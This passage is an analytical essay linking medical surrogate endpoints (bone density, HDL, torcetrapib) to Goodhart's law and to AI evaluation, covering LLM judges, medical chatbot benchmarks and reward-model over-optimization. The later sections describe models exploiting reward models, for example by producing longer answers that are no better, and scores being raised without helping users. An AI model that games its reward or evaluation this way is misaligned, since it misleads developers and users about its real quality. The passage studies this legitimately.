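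Bone density, by contrast, has continued to predict fracture reduction with new kinds of treatment. Romosozumab raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than teriparatide and related drugs, but its effect on fractures fell within the range that the SABRE line predicted. Vilaca and colleagues also added three trials in which women took a bone-building drug followed by one that slows bone loss. The r² for vertebral fractures was 0.71 with these trials and 0.73 without them.

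Fluoride should also be the exception because it acts on the bone mineral itself, while the other drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, according to IFP's *Proxy Praxis* essay on SABRE. This gives a rule for when to trust density, although the rule came after fluoride had failed. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need further evidence if it prevents fractures in ways that hip density does not reflect. The same caution should apply to a new mechanism that might weaken bone.

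The validity of extra heartbeats as a marker is disputed because researchers have not found a drug that suppresses them and does nothing else to the heart. Amiodarone comes closest, but it acts on the heart in so many ways that its results are only weak evidence against suppressing extra beats as a treatment target. The evidence that encainide and flecainide caused harm is much stronger than the evidence that the marker is worthless.

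Reviewers disagree about how firmly to blame torcetrapib's side effects for the excess deaths among patients taking it. Armitage and colleagues attribute the increased risk of death to off-target effects without qualification, while *HDL/ApoA-1 infusion and ApoA-1 gene therapy in atherosclerosis* says only that the rise in blood pressure may have contributed to the drug's failure. The evidence better supports the stronger statement, because later CETP inhibitors did not cause excess deaths. Torcetrapib also shows that an invalid marker and a harmful treatment can occur together. HDL was an invalid target, so raising it could not deliver the benefit the drug's developers expected, and an unrelated effect of the molecule probably killed people.

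### What the two definitions make of these cases

HDL fits Garrabrant's 2017 definition of causal Goodhart, which covers any proxy that correlates with the goal without causing it. Under this definition, an invalid marker becomes a case of causal Goodhart when a drug moves it, so it doesn't need a separate name.

Manheim and Garrabrant, in whose definition the intervention itself changes the relation between proxy and goal, divided causal Goodhart into three subtypes.

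- **Metric manipulation.** Someone sets the proxy directly and leaves everything else alone. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches nobody anything. A CETP inhibitor does much the same to HDL cholesterol by stopping it from leaving the particles.
- **Intermediary intervention.** The goal affects the proxy through an intermediate step, and someone acts on that step. The dialysis trial of epoetin may be an example. Healthier patients probably maintain a higher hematocrit, whereas epoetin raises it however healthy the patient is.
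- **Shared cause intervention.** A third factor drives both the proxy and the goal, and someone changes that factor. Exercise may work this way, since it raises HDL and also improves other risk factors.

A shared cause intervention is less harmful at first than the other two, because the goal improves along with the proxy, but it can later make the proxy less informative. Suppose differences in fitness explain most of the link between HDL and heart disease, and a program brings everyone to the same level of fitness. People will still differ in HDL for other reasons, but doctors will learn little from those differences about who is at risk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less closely correlated.

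Manheim and Garrabrant also describe mistakes about causes that do not count as causal Goodhart. With an ignored shared cause, someone thinks the proxy leads to the goal when a third factor causes both. With an ignored additional cause, the goal depends on several things and the proxy is related to only some of them. If someone with either mistaken model only selects cases with high proxy values, Manheim and Garrabrant class the resulting failure as regressional or extremal.

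Doctors who prescribe a drug intervene as well as select, and according to the paper, a mistaken understanding of causes can produce causal Goodhart when someone intervenes. But in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim applies the term when an action changes the causal structure, not when someone is mistaken about it. His example is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, by people who overlook that the birds also eat other pests.

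Under Manheim's stricter rule, HDL is probably not a case of causal Goodhart, because researchers were wrong about what HDL does and the drugs did not change its function. Under the paper's subtypes, however, raising HDL with a CETP inhibitor is metric manipulation. Unlike the paper, Manheim's post also treats causal Goodhart as always a mistake of understanding.

Fluoride is the better match for the general idea that an intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. But it fits none of the three subtypes well, because in each of them the proxy ends up with no effect on the goal, whereas denser bone is normally stronger. The closest subtype is the ignored additional cause, since people who looked only at density ignored bone quality. If quality had varied at random, ignoring it would only have made their predictions noisier, but fluoride lowered quality while it raised density.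 Manheim and Garrabrant do describe someone changing a cause that the original model left out, but only when an agent does so in pursuit of an incentive. Nobody gave fluoride to make bone look stronger than it was, so the medical case needs a type that the paper does not have.

### Sampling people instead of treating them

Garrabrant proposed a test that checks whether the goal is high in cases where the proxy is already high without intervention. If it is, the failure came from intervening, which makes it causal Goodhart rather than one of his other three types.

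People whose HDL is naturally high have fewer heart attacks, heart attack survivors with few extra beats live longer, and women with dense bones have fewer fractures. In each case, the marker predicts the outcome when no drug has changed it. Torcetrapib fits this pattern too, because people who naturally have high HDL and low LDL do not die sooner.

Garrabrant designed the test to separate failures of intervention from failures of selection, and it does. It can't distinguish cases where the marker was invalid, where the treatment broke it, or where the drug did harm by another route, because all three pass. In medicine the test amounts to asking whether the marker predicted the outcome without the drug, and trialists would not have adopted a marker that didn't.

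HDL may be a partial exception at the top of its range. Evacetrapib raised HDL by 132%, which would take a patient from 40 mg/dl to about 93, a level that few people reach naturally. *HDL Function across the Lifespan* notes that high HDL can go with higher mortality, partly because heavy drinking raises HDL. People with an HDL of 93 might therefore not be unusually healthy, in which case the failure would be partly extremal. But extreme values can't be the main explanation, because dalcetrapib did not help either, and it would take the same patient only from 40 to 50, well within the ordinary range.

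Some of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law is also of limited use here because it models sampling rather than treatment. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization by considering only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In the weak form of the law, the proxy and the goal stop being correlated as the threshold rises. In the strong form, the goal falls toward its minimum. Applied to HDL, the model would describe recruiting people with higher and higher natural levels. It doesn't cover a drug that raises HDL in people who would otherwise have low levels.

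Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, come closer by building the causal structure into the model. They distinguish three structures, including one in which a confounder drives both proxy and goal, and argue that a system that ignores the structure when it learns can end up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. Researchers made roughly this mistake when they read the population data on HDL as if HDL were the cause.

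Garrabrant's test could separate the two diagnoses if it sampled treatments instead of people. Drugs that raise bone density more also prevent more fractures, but larger rises in HDL are not associated with fewer heart attacks across drugs after accounting for LDL and similar particles. This trial-level comparison can only include treatments already tested. In 1990, the sample of bone drugs tested in fracture trials would have been tiny, and fluoride would have been a conspicuous part of it.

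### Does an invalid marker need its own category?

There is a good argument that "the marker was invalid" and "the treatment broke it" describe the same event. Before anyone developed a CETP inhibitor, higher HDL went with a lower risk of heart disease. In patients on a CETP inhibitor, HDL rose without a corresponding fall in risk. The treatment did break the relation, and so will any drug that directly changes a marker that correlates with the outcome without causing it.

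No marker is valid for every possible treatment. Bone density failed to predict fluoride's effect on fractures, and torcetrapib lowered LDL, one of the best markers in medicine, but increased cardiovascular events. The set of treatments for which a marker is valid is large for LDL, smaller for bone density and perhaps empty for HDL, so the difference is one of degree. Under the earlier definition, a marker is invalid if no "ordinary" way of changing it would also change the outcome, but what counts as ordinary depends on which drugs chemists have invented so far.

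Mateusz gives a further reason to merge the two explanations in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post on work at the research group Convergence Analysis. He writes that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by intervening on something in it. If an intervention seems to break a relation, the diagram left something out. A diagram of bone strength that included mineral quality would have predicted fluoride's failure. On this account, fluoride broke nothing, because the investigators' diagram was already incomplete, as was the diagram of anyone who thought that HDL prevented heart attacks.

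That logic is right, but the two diagnoses still call for different decisions, and the wrong diagnosis is expensive. Sundeep Khosla told Healio that regulators accept blood pressure and blood sugar as markers for drugs, and that osteoporosis became the exception among chronic diseases because of fluoride. For about three decades, companies had to count fractures in trials that, according to IFP, typically needed 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost more than $500 million. Part of that caution was reasonable because nobody had pooled the evidence, but a marker that one unusual drug had broken was long treated almost as if it were invalid.

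The opposite mistake is to keep defending an invalid marker by blaming each drug. After torcetrapib failed, its side effects made it reasonable to try again with a drug that had fewer of them, but this became less reasonable as dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and niacin failed too. Six large trials of these four drugs and CSL112 infusions enrolled more than 90,000 patients, and none established a benefit from raising HDL. Each failure may have its own explanation, but someone who accepts every such explanation can never conclude that a marker is invalid.

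A second reply concerns the word "collapse" in Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to counting regressional failures as cases of the law, because a proxy that was imperfect from the start and got no worse under optimization has not ceased to be a good measure. The post does not extend this objection to invalid markers, but one could. Whether an invalid marker is an instance of the law then depends on how the marker is used. HDL was a good predictor of who would have a heart attack, and it stopped being one in people on CETP inhibitors. But it was never a good drug target, so in that use it did not collapse.

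The difference between an invalid marker and one that a treatment broke is a matter of degree, but both labels are worth keeping. Researchers should classify a marker by how many independent ways it has been changed and what happened to the outcome. If several unrelated ways of changing the marker also changed the outcome and one did not, trialists should restrict the marker to suitable treatments. If several unrelated ways all failed to change the outcome, they should drop it. Many markers can't be classified yet because only one drug has been tried. This was true of bone density in 1990, when it would have been premature to call it invalid. It is still nearly true of cardiac output, and of hemoglobin level in sickle cell disease.

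### Where off-target harm belongs

Torcetrapib would have killed as many of the people who took it if nobody had measured their cholesterol. The harm itself did not depend on how the marker relates to the outcome, so it is odd to call it a Goodhart failure. Goodhart's law applies to the decision to use the drug, because researchers judged torcetrapib promising by a measure that did not reflect its worst effect.

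An off-target harm can be hard to tell from a broken link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of gain in a marker normally prevents one fracture per 1,000 patients. A drug raises the marker by 10 points and the number of fractures does not change. Either the gain prevented nothing, or it prevented 10 fractures and the drug caused 10 others. Testing half the dose might separate the two explanations. If the separate harm stays at 10 fractures while the marker gain falls to 5 points, there will be 5 extra fractures. But if the harm shrinks along with the dose, the number of fractures will again be unchanged, as it would be if the link were broken. In the equation used for milrinone, a harm that grows in proportion to the marker gain turns d × b + e into d × (b − k), where k is the harm that comes with each point, and this is the same formula as for a weaker b.

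Outcome data alone may never settle whether a drug's harm was off-target or came from breaking the link between marker and outcome, so researchers have to look at the mechanism. They can ask whether it is possible, at least in principle, to undo the harm and keep the gain in the marker. If they gave torcetrapib with a drug that blocks aldosterone, HDL would stay high. But they could not make fluoride-treated bone less brittle without removing the altered mineral, which is part of what the scan counted as a gain. By that standard, torcetrapib's harm was off-target, while fluoride broke the link between bone density and fracture risk.

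Mateusz offers another way to sort these cases, by when the causal model went wrong:

- **Learning failure.** The model was already wrong when people formed it.
- **Transfer failure.** The model was right at the time, but circumstances changed before anyone acted on it.
- **Non-interference failure.** The model would have stayed right if the action itself had not had effects through what he calls "invisible side channels".

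HDL is a learning failure. Mateusz's own medical example, the amyloid plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is probably one too. Drug developers targeted the plaques because they suspected that the plaques advanced the disease, but they may be only a symptom. A transfer failure can happen without a mistake or a harmful drug. Progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer, which became a weaker surrogate as later treatments improved, is a likely example. The deaths caused by torcetrapib and the brittle bone caused by fluoride are both non-interference failures.

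This typology is more useful than the 2018 subtypes for the medical cases because it covers off-target harm. It also puts invalid markers and broken markers in different groups, which supports keeping separate names for them. However, researchers can usually tell a learning failure from a non-interference failure only after they know what went wrong. Torcetrapib also belongs in two groups, since the belief in HDL was a learning failure.

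Off-target harm is easier to understand when a proxy measures only some of the things people want. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this a subset proxy and distinguishes it from a correlated proxy, which measures something other than what people want. HDL is a correlated proxy. Progression-free survival is closer to a subset proxy, because patients do want to keep their cancer under control, but they also want to survive an infection.

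Neth studies a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which improving anything uses up limited resources. They show that maximizing a subset proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth illustrates this with two good things, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. If x is disease control and y is resistance to infection, a patient who starts with 3 of each has a total of 6. A treatment that maximizes disease control alone raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0, so the total drops to about 4.25. The best available total is about 6.6, with equal amounts of both.

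Neth points out that the harm is not inevitable. A patient who starts with 2 of each has a total of 4, and maximizing disease control raises it to 4.25. The possible loss depends on the starting point. Something similar might be true of venetoclax if some patients gain enough control of their myeloma to make up for the added danger from infection.

The model applies only when improving the marker makes something else worse. That is plausible for cancer drugs, which may damage the immune system as they kill tumor cells. It doesn't describe torcetrapib, because later CETP inhibitors raised HDL without its side effects.

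### Choosing among compounds by their markers

In the cases so far, the marker failed because someone intervened. Drug companies also select compounds, testing many and taking forward those that move the marker most. This selection causes failures of its own, which Garrabrant's test would not remove.

The simplest of these is regressional. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value also tends to select favorable noise. Suppose compounds' true effects on a marker have a standard deviation of 5 points, and small early trials add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. A compound's expected true advantage is then 25 ÷ (25 + 25), or half, of its measured advantage. A compound that measures 20 points better than average is, on average, 10 points better. It is still the best choice on the evidence, but a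 later trial will probably show a smaller effect.

The compound that moves a marker most is more dangerous on average than the others if its effect on the marker and its off-target effects come from the same property, such as a high dose or a tendency to act on many proteins at once. If the two effects are unrelated, choosing by marker adds no danger on average. The CETP inhibitors show no sign of a link, since torcetrapib raised HDL less than evacetrapib and anacetrapib did, but four drugs are too few to reveal a modest one.

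Picking the strongest compound can also push a marker beyond the range in which researchers studied it, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Defects in the mineral of fluoride-treated bone explain fluoride's failure better than the size of its density gain does. Fluoride raised spinal density by a very large amount, but its gain at the hip, 10% to 12% over four years, was not extreme. In one of the trials that Vilaca and colleagues added, romosozumab followed by denosumab left hip density about 5.5% higher than the comparison treatment did after two years, roughly the same pace, and fractures fell about as much as that gain predicted.

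Incentives may make selection worse. Once a regulator accepts a marker, a company profits from compounds that move it whether or not patients benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Incentives can have this effect without any intent to deceive. A company only has to drop compounds that do little for the marker, including some that might have helped patients by another path, as interferon-gamma did in chronic granulomatous disease.

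Researchers usually protect against selection effects with a second measurement that does not share the marker's errors. They can then choose a compound by one measure and judge it by the other. For bone drugs, the second measurement is the force needed to break an animal's bones. For torcetrapib, it could have been blood pressure. *HDL Function across the Lifespan* reports that the drug's mid-stage trials had already shown a rise in blood pressure, and that its developers hurried it into the large trial anyway.

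## AI evaluation scores and reward models as surrogate endpoints

Companies that build AI systems also use surrogate endpoints, choosing among candidates by scores that are quicker to obtain than the outcomes they want. An engineer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions can score the new version on stored tasks before any customer uses it, but finding out whether customers are better off takes an experiment on live users. Because people cannot grade every answer, developers also train language models to raise a surrogate score that a second model assigns.

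| Case | Marker | Outcome | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Change in score on stored tasks | Change in what users do, such as getting a problem solved | A change to the product |
| Medical chatbots | Accuracy on a benchmark | Whether people who use the chatbot identify their condition | Giving people the chatbot |
| Training on a reward model | The reward model's score | Quality of the answers, as people judge it | Training a language model to raise the score |
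| Choosing a reward model | Its accuracy on a benchmark | Quality of the language model that results | Replacing one reward model with another |

### Four claims about an evaluation

The case closest to a drug trial is offline evaluation, which scores an AI system on stored tasks before it is tried on users. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, gives the example of a customer support agent. A team runs a new version of the agent on stored tickets, and an LLM judge, a second language model that grades text, decides whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who do not write again within seven days. The intervention may be a new prompt, a new way of looking up documents or a different underlying model.

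People who call such an evaluation valid may be making any of four claims:

1. At the output level, the judge's verdicts on single replies agree with human verdicts.
2. Across systems, the evaluation ranks different models in the order that people would.
3. At the unit level, the score meets Prentice's criteria among the users in a single experiment.
4. At the trial level, product changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more.

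Teams usually gather evidence for the first two claims, but deciding what to ship requires the fourth. The first two were not enough for HDL, which laboratories could measure well but which was still a poor drug target. The third claim is hard to check with an offline evaluation because the judge scores replies to stored tickets, while the outcomes come from live customers. A drug trial records both the marker and the outcome for every patient, but an offline evaluation has no case with both values.

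The evidence for the first claim can also be weaker than it looks. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examined a score meant to find prompts that one language model refuses to answer and another does not. The score used only the first 50 characters of each response, and it agreed almost perfectly with a keyword rule that used the same 50 characters (AUC 0.985). AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a judge's verdict on the complete responses, the score's AUC was 0.592. One model tended to open with "Here's a thinking process" and the other with a stock refusal. Both the score and the keyword rule counted that as a disagreement, although both models went on to refuse in 11 of the 13 pairs that the rule flagged.

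People disagree about what counts as a refusal, so Weon and Kang repeated the test on questions with right and wrong answers, changing only the length of text that the score and its check shared. At 50 characters, the score's AUC against the check was 0.184 higher than its AUC against correctness. At 120 characters or more, the difference was at most 0.045. They recommend recomputing the check from text that the score did not use. Cholesterol tests pose the same problem, because two laboratories that both used the Friedewald formula for patients on a CETP inhibitor would get similar but wrong results.

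### Ship, test or kill

To support the fourth claim, a team needs a record of past product changes. The record must include each one's change in the evaluation score and its change in the outcome from an A/B test, a randomized experiment on live users. From these pairs, Schultzberg estimates how the outcome follows the score and how widely the results scatter. For a new change with only a score, the team then calculates the chance that its true effect on the outcome is zero or negative. If that chance is below a limit the team has chosen, it ships the change without an A/B test. If the chance that the change helps is below the limit, the team drops it. Otherwise, the team runs an A/B test.

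In the support example, past changes raised the true evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. They raised the true share of solved problems by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial-level R² is 0.6, and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point. If the effects follow a normal distribution, these figures give

expected effect on solved problems = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured score gain − 0.5).

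True effects scatter around the predicted effect with a standard deviation of about 0.22. A measured gain of 2.94 points predicts an effect of 0.28 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, leaving a 10% chance that the change has no effect or does harm. With a limit of 10%, the team ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points and drops those that lose 3.02 or more. The threshold for shipping corresponds to the surrogate threshold effect that SABRE calculated for bone density.

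Schultzberg also works out how the rule performs when the relation is weaker or stronger.

| Trial-level R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which would be exceptional in medicine, more than half of the product changes would need an experiment, because most are small and few clear the threshold.

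As in drug trials, noise in the old data lowers R², and in this example it makes a true value of 0.6 look like 0.24. Schultzberg removes this bias by subtracting the known error variances. But many teams run A/B tests only on changes that have passed an informal offline check, so their records cover a narrow range of scores. That range can be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts, and in one such case a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. The correction also needs a long record. In simulations with a limit of 5%, 20% of teams with 100 past changes and 6% of teams with 400 shipped too many bad changes under the rule. Few drug classes have had close to 100 trials.

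### A judge that is less accurate on the new version

Collecting more data does not correct an LLM judge's bias. If the judge is equally inaccurate on the old and new versions of an AI system, it shrinks every measured change in the same proportion, which does little damage. But if it is less accurate on one version, it can make the worse version score higher.

Suppose the new version raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but its slightly different style makes the judge reject a few more of its good replies.

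| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| **All replies that the judge passes** | **58.55%** | **58.30%** |

A true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Running the evaluation on more tickets would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. This could happen in practice because language models tend to favor their own text, so replacing the model behind the agent can change the judge's accuracy. CETP inhibitors similarly changed the accuracy of the Friedewald formula, which estimates LDL cholesterol.

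Schultzberg recommends having people label a sample of replies from both versions so that the team can estimate the judge's accuracy on each and correct for the difference. Without those labels, the score may be nearly useless. If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 3 points, a measured loss of 0.25 points could correspond to anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

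### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The archive holds 32,487 experiments. He started with 4,873 of them, discarded those with faulty randomization or too few views, and kept one headline change from each remaining experiment, which left 183.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, was instructed to rate each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. The model rated each headline five times. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

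After correction for noise, the R² between the change in rating and the change in clicks was 0.023. Noise should have lowered the uncorrected value only to about 68% of the true one, so it can't explain such a low figure. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points to ship a headline, but the largest possible gain was 100, so it shipped nothing and sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. Schultzberg also looked within 10 types of headline change, such as adding or removing a particular feature, but each type had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to show whether the score worked for some of them.

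The result is weak evidence about offline evaluations in general, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was engagement. A headline may attract clicks because it holds back the point, and an evaluation designed to measure engagement might predict clicks much better. Still, the test shows that the rule can stop a team from acting on a score that is precise but irrelevant. A team that had checked only whether the judge rated clarity the way people do might have published the clearest headlines and expected more readers.

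Either of the two measurements could also arguably be the surrogate. If a clear headline serves readers better than one that makes them click, clicks are the poor proxy, and an A/B test that measures clicks would not show this.

### Why the evidence disappears once the score decides

A team that adopts the rule stops collecting the data that justified it, which included both a score and an A/B test for each change. It now tests only changes with middling scores, so it has no outcome data for the changes it ships based on their score, which are the ones that could harm users.

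Schultzberg simulated what happens if the relation between score and outcome fails among the high scorers. This might happen if engineers find ways to raise the judge's score without helping customers. In the simulation, each point of true score gain beyond 2 makes the outcome worse. The team still ships about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those shipped do nothing or do harm, instead of the promised 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the failure in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

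His remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes the rule would ship anyway. When the team audited 40% of them, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds of changes. The audits can run alongside the launch, so they do not delay it. The choice must be random, because if engineers audited only the changes they doubted, they would learn little about the others.

Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval are a similar safeguard, although many of them measure another surrogate. For osteoporosis, the equivalent of an audit would be to choose at random some of the drugs approved on the basis of hip density and run trials that count fractures.

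### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

When a language model gives medical advice, the outcome also depends on the person using it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions. Given complete written cases, the models named the condition correctly 95% of the time. People who used the same models were right 34% of the time, no better than people without them. The models alone chose the right next step, such as staying at home or going to the hospital, in 56% of cases, compared with 44% for their users.

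Raman and colleagues broke the gap down by changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors write the case, in one complete message | 95% |
| Patients write the message | 83% |
| Patients and model exchange several messages | 64% |
| Patients reach their own conclusion | 34% |

A better benchmark could include messages from patients and longer conversations, which account for 31 of the 61 points. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so a benchmark could not include them. This split is approximate because the 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, the size of each step depends on their order, and all the data come from one trial.

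On this basis Raman and colleagues propose an evaluation in stages, modeled on the phases of clinical trials:

1. Compare the benchmark's assumptions, which its designers should publish on a standard card, with the way people will use the model.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations.
3. Measure how far performance falls on them, and improve the model until the fall is small.
4. Rank the remaining assumptions about what people do with the answers, by importance and by how much evidence already exists.
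5. Test the most important ones in behavioral studies or randomized trials.

They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions, but their protocol would catch a failure like the one in the trial before the public used the product.

Unlike the medical failures, the fall from 95% to 34% shows only that the benchmark overstates how well people do, not that improvements on the benchmark fail to help them. A scale that reads 10 kilograms too high can still show that someone is losing weight. To test the fourth claim, researchers would have to compare several models or versions and see whether those with higher benchmark scores helped users more.

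Another trial that Raman and colleagues describe is a closer match because it compares effects. Health workers who used a language model rethought their diagnoses and test orders, and they rated the notes written with its help more favorably. Their opinion was the marker. The model did not improve the outcome, which was their ability to give tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

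### Reward models and over-optimization

When developers use an evaluation score as a training target, the AI system changes in response to the score. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

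Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the large one. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models, using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

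With both methods, the score that the researchers were optimizing kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from those of the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the improvement turns into harm. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

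They used answer length to illustrate both causal and extremal Goodhart. For causal Goodhart, suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. HDL shows the same pattern. For extremal Goodhart, longer answers may really be better over the ordinary range but stop being better beyond it. In other experiments, they had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

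If training against a reward model makes answers longer but no better, the reward model may have been invalid from the start, or the training may have broken it. Deaths on a drug can likewise have several explanations. With AI systems, an experimenter can test this directly by padding an ordinary answer without adding information and asking people whether it has improved. If it has not, length was never a cause of quality, and the reward model was wrong even for ordinary answers. To run a comparable test on HDL, cardiologists had to look for rare gene variants.

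Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason the gold score fell. They showed that simple noise would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, and they expected causal Goodhart to behave similarly. They did not test this explanation separately.

The experiment's gold score came from another reward model, so the experiment also could not detect errors that the two models shared, or any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. As evidence about real training, it is closer to a dose-finding study in animals than to a trial with patients.

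### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

A developer choosing between reward models usually looks at accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks as people did. Accuracy is an individual-level association because it concerns single pairs of answers. The developer needs a trial-level association between the accuracy of reward models and the quality of the language models they train, with each reward model treated as a drug and language model quality as the outcome. Several groups have tested for this association since 2024.

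*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and compared it with RewardBench, the first such benchmark. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores trained worse language models. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) concludes from such results that accuracy alone may not indicate how useful a reward model is for training.

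*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor benchmark, allows a rough check of whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. It lists eight strong reward models compatible with the language model being trained. Their benchmark scores run from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them by reinforcement learning all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model, and the one with the highest produced the sixth best. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, or about 0.35 if best-of-n sampling replaces training.

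Neither figure is precise with so few models. The trained models also differ so little that chance could explain their ranking, in which case no benchmark could have predicted it. The comparison shows that accuracy does not help in choosing among good reward models, but it does not show that a very inaccurate one would do as well.

Benchmarks that test whether a reward model can predict particular people's preferences do slightly better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three such benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the resulting language models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. After training, the best of the three benchmarks reached 0.37 and the others 0.14 and 0.03. With best-of-n sampling, the correlations were 0.26 for the best and 0.09 for the other two.

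The most worrying result resembles the surrogate paradox. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily when a language model was trained on either one, but one language model kept improving while the other collapsed on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the collapse. The comparison covers one pair of reward models, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

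However, *RM-Bench* (2024) finds that reward models with higher accuracy on its hardest comparisons train language models that depend less on length and formatting for their scores. Accuracy may predict this outcome because the outcome is narrow and close to what the benchmark tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the result much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with that result. The pattern held with a different set of prompts and a different measure of quality. On this evidence, accuracy is a reasonable marker only within a narrow context of use.

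In most of these studies, the outcome is also a surrogate, which weakens their findings. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* judged the trained language models with other reward models, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used a reward model as the true standard and a GPT model as a second judge. If the judging model shares a bias with some of the reward models, such as favoring long answers, it will make those reward models seem better for training than they are. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, rightly says that the relation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance "remains poorly understood".

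### What carries over from medicine

The clearest lesson is to test a marker by intervening. Developers learn little about a reward model by scoring it on more pairs of answers, just as cardiologists learned little about HDL as a target by measuring it in more people. Developers have to train a language model on the reward model and then measure the language model in some other way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* notes that its benchmark was checked this way and that the original RewardBench was not.

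Evidence from one class of interventions also does not automatically apply to another. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the evaluation predicted outcomes well for prompt changes (R² of 0.72) and hardly at all for swaps of the underlying model (0.02). Pooling the two gave 0.27, which is accurate for neither class. When the team applied the pooled rule to model swaps with an error limit of 5%, 10.6% of the swaps it shipped did nothing or did harm. A rule fitted to model swaps alone would have sent every swap to an A/B test. Schultzberg therefore advises teams to define the classes before looking at the data. Benchmarks that compare very different models are the extreme case of pooling, because a large gap in ability makes almost any score look predictive.

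Looking for off-target harm means measuring things that the score leaves out. The researchers detected the collapse in *R-Align* only because they tested the language model separately on several kinds of task. These additional measurements must also be independent of the score.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, built a measurement of this kind for AI agents that write software tests. Each agent had to write a test that detects a bug in a given program, and LLM judges scored how well the agent had worked. The researchers compared those scores with whether the test failed on the faulty program, passed after the real fix, and still failed after an unrelated change. Neither the agents nor the judges could see this outcome.

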